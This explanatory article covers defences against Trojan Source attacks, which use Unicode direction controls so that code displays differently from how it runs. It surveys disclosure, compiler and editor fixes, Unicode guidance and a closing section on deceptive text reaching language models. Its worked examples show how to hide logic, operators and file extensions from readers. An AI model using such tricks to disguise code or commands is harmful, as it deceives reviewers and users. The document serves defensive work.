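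If companies treat direction controls the same way, their response will depend on where the reordered text appears. They would be more likely to fix an approval prompt that shows a different command from the one the agent runs than a chatbot answer that repeats a disguised file name.

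## Defences, and the dispute over who should provide them

Boucher and Anderson reported the Trojan Source attack in confidence to nineteen companies and organisations, most of them makers of compilers, interpreters, editors or code-hosting sites. They sent the first reports on 25 July 2021 and published the attack on 1 November, which gave the first recipients 99 days to prepare fixes. All nineteen confirmed receipt, and nine committed to releasing a patch.

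### The disclosure as a natural experiment

*Talking Trojan* (2022) analyses this disclosure as a natural experiment. The same flaw affected most compilers, interpreters, editors and code repositories, so researchers could compare how firms and non-profits responded. They could also compare firms that handled the report themselves with firms that outsourced the work.

Boucher and Anderson's experiment was loosely controlled. They contacted some organisations later than others, as they found more affected products, and learned along the way which wording worked. The recipients also faced different tasks, since a warning on a website may be much easier to add than a check in a compiler. With only nineteen organisations, the effects of these differences are hard to separate.

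Seven of the nineteen received reports through an outside platform, six through their own web forms and six by email. Eleven had a bug bounty programme, which offers payment for reporting security flaws, and five of the eleven paid. The payments averaged $2,246.40 and totalled about $11,200.

Boucher and Anderson found that recipients tended to close a report immediately if it did not match a familiar type of flaw. Reports that named specific products at risk were the most effective. CERT/CC, a coordination centre sponsored by the US government, accepted the case on 9 September. It gave the affected companies a private discussion board and brought in three more. On 18 October, Boucher and Anderson told the security teams of 21 operating systems through a mailing list that allows at most 14 days of secrecy, exactly the time that remained.

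On the same day, MITRE issued two entries in the public register of security flaws: CVE-2021-42574 for the reordering attack and CVE-2021-42694 for the related homoglyph attack. The supplier of the affected product normally requests such an entry, but Boucher and Anderson had to turn to MITRE, the issuer of last resort. Both entries name the Unicode specification as the affected product, rather than any compiler or editor.

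The Unicode Consortium's specialists did not accept that description. Davis and colleagues pointed out that the standard had documented the controls' behaviour since its first version in 1991. They planned to ask MITRE for more accurate wording and ruled out changing the bidirectional algorithm. *Status report of the source code working group for UTC #171* (Leroy and Davis, April 2022) reported that the group had drafted new wording and begun talks with MITRE.

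### What the toolmakers changed

Boucher and Anderson list these responses in their 2023 paper:

| Tool | Response |
|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Stops with an error if it finds unescaped direction controls |
| GCC | Warns about misuse of direction controls, through an option called -Wbidi-chars that is on by default |
| LLVM, the project behind the Clang compiler | Added checks to clang-tidy, a separate tool, but no compiler warning |
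| Java | No change, because its developers consider the attack a problem for code editors |
| GitHub | Shows a warning banner and the controls' code points |
| Bitbucket | Shows the controls' code points |
| GitLab | Shows the controls and possible homoglyphs |
| Visual Studio Code | Shows the controls and possible homoglyphs by default |
| Emacs | Highlights controls that it judges suspicious |

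Rust had its fix ready on the day of publication. According to SiliconANGLE (2021), version 1.56.1 added two "deny-by-default" checks, which stop the program from compiling unless the programmer turns them off. GCC's warning is weaker because the build continues even if nobody reads the message. The LLVM developers kept their checks out of the compiler for speed and put them in clang-tidy, so the checks protect only programmers who run that tool.

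When Boucher and Anderson wrote the paper, no programming language had changed its specification, so all twelve languages they had tested were still formally vulnerable, even where a compiler had a defence.

Visual Studio Code has arranged code by its tokens since version 1.66, which is a stronger defence than showing the bidirectional control characters. GitHub announced its warning about hidden Unicode text in 2025.

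### Compiler or editor

Boucher and Anderson want compilers to provide the main defence. On the day they published, the programmer Russ Cox argued against this in a blog post, *On “Trojan Source” Attacks* (2021).

Cox's main objection is that many programs besides compilers act on text files. A software project also has files that list its dependencies or tell other programs how to build it, and most of them allow comments or strings. He names ten such files and says there are many more. He notes that Rust's new version changed the compiler but apparently not Cargo, the tool that builds Rust projects, so a similar attack could probably still work in Cargo's settings file. A typical project has one review tool and a few common editors, and if those show the control characters, they protect every kind of file.

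Cox also doubts that the attack deserves so much attention. He links to earlier examples in Go, Rust, C++ and Ruby, dated from 2017 to 2020. He thinks that people who accept code from strangers rarely read it carefully enough for an attacker to need invisible characters, and that an attacker could hide a malicious change in subtler ways that are easier to deny. He fears that a compiler check would give a false sense of security and draw effort away from better review.

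Boucher and Anderson acknowledge the argument that a compiler's job is to compile code and that linters, separate tools that look for questionable code, should handle such problems. They reply that a check in the compiler protects as much software as possible. Most C compilers already warn by default about gets, an unsafe function for reading text, and Boucher and Anderson see direction controls as a similar case. They also want the defence to be on by default.

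Compilers should check for bidirectional controls, even though Cox is right that this leaves many files unprotected and other defences are needed too. A compiler only has to find a control whose effect extends beyond a comment or string, which is much easier than deciding whether code is malicious. The check also protects people whom a review website cannot reach, such as a developer who copies a function from a forum and never submits it for review. Editors can protect files that compilers don't check, such as configuration files, and can show a reviewer what is wrong before anyone accepts the change.

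The dispute is partly about who has to act first. Boucher and Anderson recommend that organisations scan for the controls every time they build their software, and stop the build if they find any, rather than wait for compilers or editors to change.

The Unicode Consortium formed a working group on source code and accepted public comments on its draft standard until 4 July 2023 (*Draft UTS #55, Unicode Source Code Handling*). In the published version, *Unicode Source Code Handling*, Leroy and Davis (2024) say that editors should display code correctly, languages should allow the marks that correct its order in plain text, and compilers or linters should warn about problems that a better display cannot solve. They say a compiler should not have to apply complicated rules about appearance to machine-generated code, because no human will look at it. This is closer to Cox's position, though they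 do not object to compiler warnings.

### Banning the controls

Boucher and Anderson say the simplest defence is to ban direction controls. A ban would stop all of their demonstrations, including the Python early return, whose only control is an RLI. A programmer who needs a control in a string could write it as an escape sequence, a visible code such as "\u202E" that the program converts into the character when it runs.

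The ban has to cover all twelve controls. Boucher and Anderson's table of controls relevant to the attack has only nine, because it leaves out the marks LRM, RLM and ALM. Solidity's check had already shown the danger of an incomplete list. Leroy and Davis give an example in C++ that needs only RLM. Their program prints a message about the number of errors it has encountered, and part of the line chooses what to print between the words "encountered" and "errors":

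```
Stored:     (errors == 0 ? "[RLM]" : " 0 [RLM]")
Displayed:  (errors == 0 ? " 0 " : "")
```

The program uses the text before the colon if the condition is true and the text after it otherwise. A reader therefore expects "encountered 0 errors" only when there are no errors, but the real program prints it when errors have occurred.

Boucher and Anderson prefer a narrower rule that bans only unterminated controls in comments and strings. They say that once every control is closed, it is "impossible to distort legitimate source code" outside those comments and strings. The C++ line is a counterexample, because directional marks have no closing character and the line contains no unterminated controls. A closed embedding can also affect the text after it, as when the book title's price appeared on the wrong side despite the closing PDF. The claim does hold for isolates.

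Neither ban helps if a line contains no controls. Leroy and Davis give an example in the language Ada, a loop that appears to run through the Hebrew alphabet from its first letter, alef, to its last, tav. With A and T for those letters, part of it reads:

```
Stored:     range 'T' .. 'A' loop
Displayed:  range 'A' .. 'T' loop
```

The stored range starts at the last letter and ends at the first, so it is empty and the loop never runs. The punctuation between the two letters is neutral, so the algorithm reverses everything from one letter to the other. The same thing can happen in a subtraction. In an example by Davis and colleagues, a three-letter Hebrew variable name makes "s = ABC-100;" display as "s = 100-CBA;".

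To prevent this, a language would have to ban Hebrew and Arabic letters altogether. Banning them only in variable names would not be enough, because the letters in the Ada example are data. Davis and colleagues complain that many reports on Trojan Source overlooked reordering that happens without control characters.

### Showing the controls

An editor or website can instead display each control as a visible symbol. The reviewer of the Python early return then has good reason to be suspicious, because a symbol appears just before the end of the description. This display also reveals the marks in the C++ line if the editor includes marks, but it reveals nothing in the Ada line.

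The editor also has to decide whether a control should still affect the text once it is visible. In their 2022 proposal, Davis and colleagues suggested treating the symbol as a single neutral character, so that the control no longer reorders anything. The 2024 standard takes the opposite position. Leroy and Davis say that the control should keep its effect, and explain why with a string that means "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google" in Arabic. In this adaptation, capitals stand for the Arabic words:

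```
Stored:                      "[RLE]YouTube IS PART OF Google[PDF]"
Displayed with the effect:   "Google FO TRAP SI YouTube"
Displayed without it:        "YouTube FO TRAP SI Google"
```

An Arabic reader starts at the right, and so reads in the first display, correctly, that YouTube is part of Google, and in the second that Google is part of YouTube. An editor that removes the control's effect to protect an English-speaking reviewer can therefore mislead an Arabic-speaking one.

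Escape sequences have the same drawback. If the programmer replaces the two controls with visible codes, the finished program displays the sentence correctly, but the source code shows the companies in the wrong order.

An editor that shows bidirectional controls as visible symbols but still lets them reorder text is safe only if it confines the reordering to the string or comment that contains the control. Otherwise, a line of code altered by a Trojan Source attack still displays as the false program, with the symbols added.

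Colour is a weaker aid. Davis and colleagues note that it does not help when two strings have changed places, because both have the same colour. It is also less useful to colour-blind people.

### Displaying each token in a fixed order

Leroy and Davis recommend that editors divide each line into tokens, display the tokens in one fixed direction throughout the file, and apply the bidirectional algorithm separately inside each token. This is a detailed version of protocol HL4.

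The units are sometimes smaller than a compiler's tokens, so Leroy and Davis call them atoms. A string has three atoms: the opening quotation mark, the contents and the closing quotation mark. A comment's opening and closing marks are also separate atoms. A number is always a single atom that reads from left to right. If every character were an atom, Hebrew and Arabic words would appear backwards.

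The missing check in C shows what this changes:

```
Stored:                   /*[RLO] } [LRI]if (isAdmin)[PDI] [LRI] begin admins only */
Displayed as plain text:  /* begin admins only */ if (isAdmin) {
Displayed by atoms:       /* begin admins only  if (isAdmin) { */
```

The controls still rearrange the words inside the comment but cannot move the mark that ends it, so a reviewer can see that the condition is part of the comment and will never run.

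In the Python example, the word "return" likewise appears after the closing quotation marks, and the C++ strings, the Ada letters and the subtraction appear in their stored order. This is the only one of the four rules that handles the Hebrew examples, and it does so without forbidding any characters.

Visual Studio already arranged code this way, according to Davis and colleagues. That may be why its Windows version garbled the attack code when Boucher and Anderson tested it, since a deceptive line can look strange in its true order. Leroy and Davis reported in April 2022 that Visual Studio Code had recently adopted the same principles.

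The method works only if the editor can parse the programming language well enough to find its strings, comments and names. Text inside a single atom can also still be reordered. For example, a variable name stored as the letter a, alef and the digit 1 looks the same as one stored as a, 1 and alef. Finding such pairs takes a separate check for names that look alike, and Leroy and Davis say that the Rust compiler's check would miss this pair.

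The four rules give these results:

| Example | Ban all twelve controls | Ban unterminated controls | Show visible symbols | Display by atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python early return | Stops it | Stops it | Shows the RLI | Shows the real program |
| C++ message with RLM | Stops it | Misses it | Shows the marks, if the editor includes them | Shows the real program |
| Ada range in Hebrew | Misses it | Misses it | Has nothing to show | Shows the real program |
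| Two names with alef and 1 | Misses them | Misses them | Has nothing to show | Displays both the same way |
| Honest Hebrew comment in a closed RLE | Rejects it | Accepts it | Adds symbols | Displays it correctly |

### The cost to people who write Hebrew and Arabic

The last row of the table matters most to programmers who write comments in a right-to-left language. Davis and colleagues give a Hebrew comment that mentions two English technical terms. In this adaptation, capitals again stand for Hebrew:

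```
Stored:     # SHOW THE TEXT PER uax9, SECTION hl4.
Displayed:  # REP TXET EHT WOHS uax9, NOITCES hl4.

Stored:     # [RLE]SHOW THE TEXT PER uax9, SECTION hl4.[PDF]
Displayed:  # .hl4 NOITCES ,uax9 REP TXET EHT WOHS
```

Without controls, a Hebrew reader who starts at the right reads the end of the sentence first. An embedding corrects the order. If a compiler bans embeddings in comments, the programmer cannot use escape sequences instead, because nothing converts them back into characters there. Davis and colleagues say that users may then have to reword or split up their comments. They suggest allowing the controls in comments that run to the end of the line, because no code follows on the same line for the controls to move.

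Displaying code by atoms removes most of this problem. Leroy and Davis recommend that each comment take its direction from its first strong character, so the Hebrew comment would appear correctly without any controls. Visual Studio Code does not follow this part of the advice and treats comments as left-to-right.

Even a perfect editor would not be enough, because people also read code in emails, terminals and compiler messages, where the software does not account for the programming language's syntax. For these, Leroy and Davis describe a tool that adds the right controls to the file itself. After a Hebrew name, for instance, it inserts an LRM so that the next token stays to its right. If a comment contains an open isolate or embedding, the tool adds the missing closing character before the mark that ends the comment. In a string, an added character would change the program's data, so the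 tool reports an error instead. It would therefore repair the C example and reject the Python one.

A project's maintainers can require everyone to run this program before submitting code, but it works only in languages that allow marks between tokens, such as Ada and Rust. Leroy and Davis say tools should not prohibit direction controls, because a complete ban would forbid the characters that make Hebrew code display correctly in a plain terminal. They suggest a warning when the effect of an embedding, override or isolate extends from one atom into another. This condition describes the danger better than a missing closing character does.

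Permitting the marks carries its own risk, as another of their examples shows:

```
Stored:     return x [RLM]<<[RLM][LRM] 8;
Displayed:  return x >> 8;
```

The two signs shift the binary digits of x in opposite directions. In 2024, Leroy and Davis presented this as valid Rust, more than two years after the compiler gained its new checks, so those checks evidently do not cover marks between tokens. Their conversion program would remove the two RLMs and reveal the true operator.

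Leroy and Davis advise against having editors highlight every letter that resembles an ASCII one, because people who write in other scripts would see so many false warnings that they would have to turn them off. Warning about every direction control could have the same effect on people who write in Hebrew or Arabic.

### Text on its way to and from a language model

Boucher's group also reported the attacks in *Bad Characters* to four suppliers of large language-processing systems before publication, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers. An application that passes text to a language model has several possible defences, but the rules for source code are hard to apply to it.

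One reason is that much of a model's input is ordinary writing. Davis and colleagues warn against requiring escapes in plain text, where the controls are needed for correct display. Another is that a ban on unterminated controls would catch very little. Someone attacking source code usually leaves a control open to move text outside a comment or string. In a chat message, an attacker can close every control. The ten-control swap in *Bad Characters* does this, as do the nested isolates that display "Anna owes Ben" as "Ben owes Anna".

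Deleting the controls is the easiest option, but it is often a mistake because a sentence stored backwards stays backwards and a Trojan Source line loses the clearest sign of an attack. In the model's answer, deleting them turns the disguised file name into "annfdp.exe", which shows the real extension but is no longer the file's exact name, so a command that uses it will not find the file.

Replacing each control with a visible code, such as "[RLO]", preserves the information about where reordering begins. The model receives the characters in their stored order, though it still has to work out how they would be displayed. Visible codes are also the clearest choice for answers and approval prompts, and OpenClaw's developers chose them for their approval prompts. The application must also keep the original text. Otherwise, a coding agent that edits a file could save the text "[RLO]" in place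 of the control character.

Rejecting any message that contains a direction control stops both kinds of deceptive text, but it also blocks people who have copied a harmless Hebrew or Persian sentence from a web page and may not know it contains controls. A gentler option is to leave the text unchanged and flag to the model or the user that it contains direction controls. However, the flag doesn't show either of them what the other sees, and it loses its value if it appears on every Hebrew message.

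In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues proposed converting the text to an image and reading it back with character-recognition software, so that the model receives what a person would see. This repairs the "Dear customer" email however the sender reordered the letters. It requires extra processing and introduces some recognition errors, including in legitimate messages. The defence is harmful for code review because the model then reads the program as displayed instead of the code that will actually run.

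Comparing the stored text with the displayed text is safer than replacing one with the other. The application can work out the display order by running the bidirectional algorithm on the stored text, so it does not need an image. Davis and colleagues say that code to detect tokens displayed out of order is relatively easy to write with existing Unicode software. Such a check would also find the Ada line, which contains no bidirectional controls.

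Comparing displayed order with stored order is harder for ordinary writing, because the two always differ in legitimate Hebrew text. One possible rule is to flag a line only if it contains no right-to-left letters and the controls still change its order. That would catch the disguised file name, the backwards greeting and the nested isolates, while ignoring a stray LRE that changes nothing. It would miss an attack if the attacker added a single Hebrew letter to the line, and it would wrongly flag the rare Latin part number that runs from right to left.

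The choices handle the four reader cases as follows:

| Choice | Trojan Source line sent as text | Sentence stored backwards | Screenshot | Controls in the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | The model reads the real program but loses the warning sign | The model gets reversed letters | No effect | The user sees stored order, but copied names change |
| Escape visibly | The model gets the real program and the warning sign | The model gets reversed letters and an explanation | No effect | The user sees the stored text and the controls |
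| Reject | The application blocks it | The application blocks it | No effect | The user gets no answer |
| Flag | The model or user gets a warning | The model or user gets a warning | No effect | The user gets a warning but still sees the misleading text |
| Replace with text read from an image | The model gets the false program | The model gets the normal sentence | No improvement | The misleading order becomes permanent |
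| Compare stored and displayed order | The application finds the difference | The application finds the difference | Works only with the original text | The application finds the difference before the user sees the answer |

If a user sends a picture of suspicious code, the assistant has to ask for the file itself.
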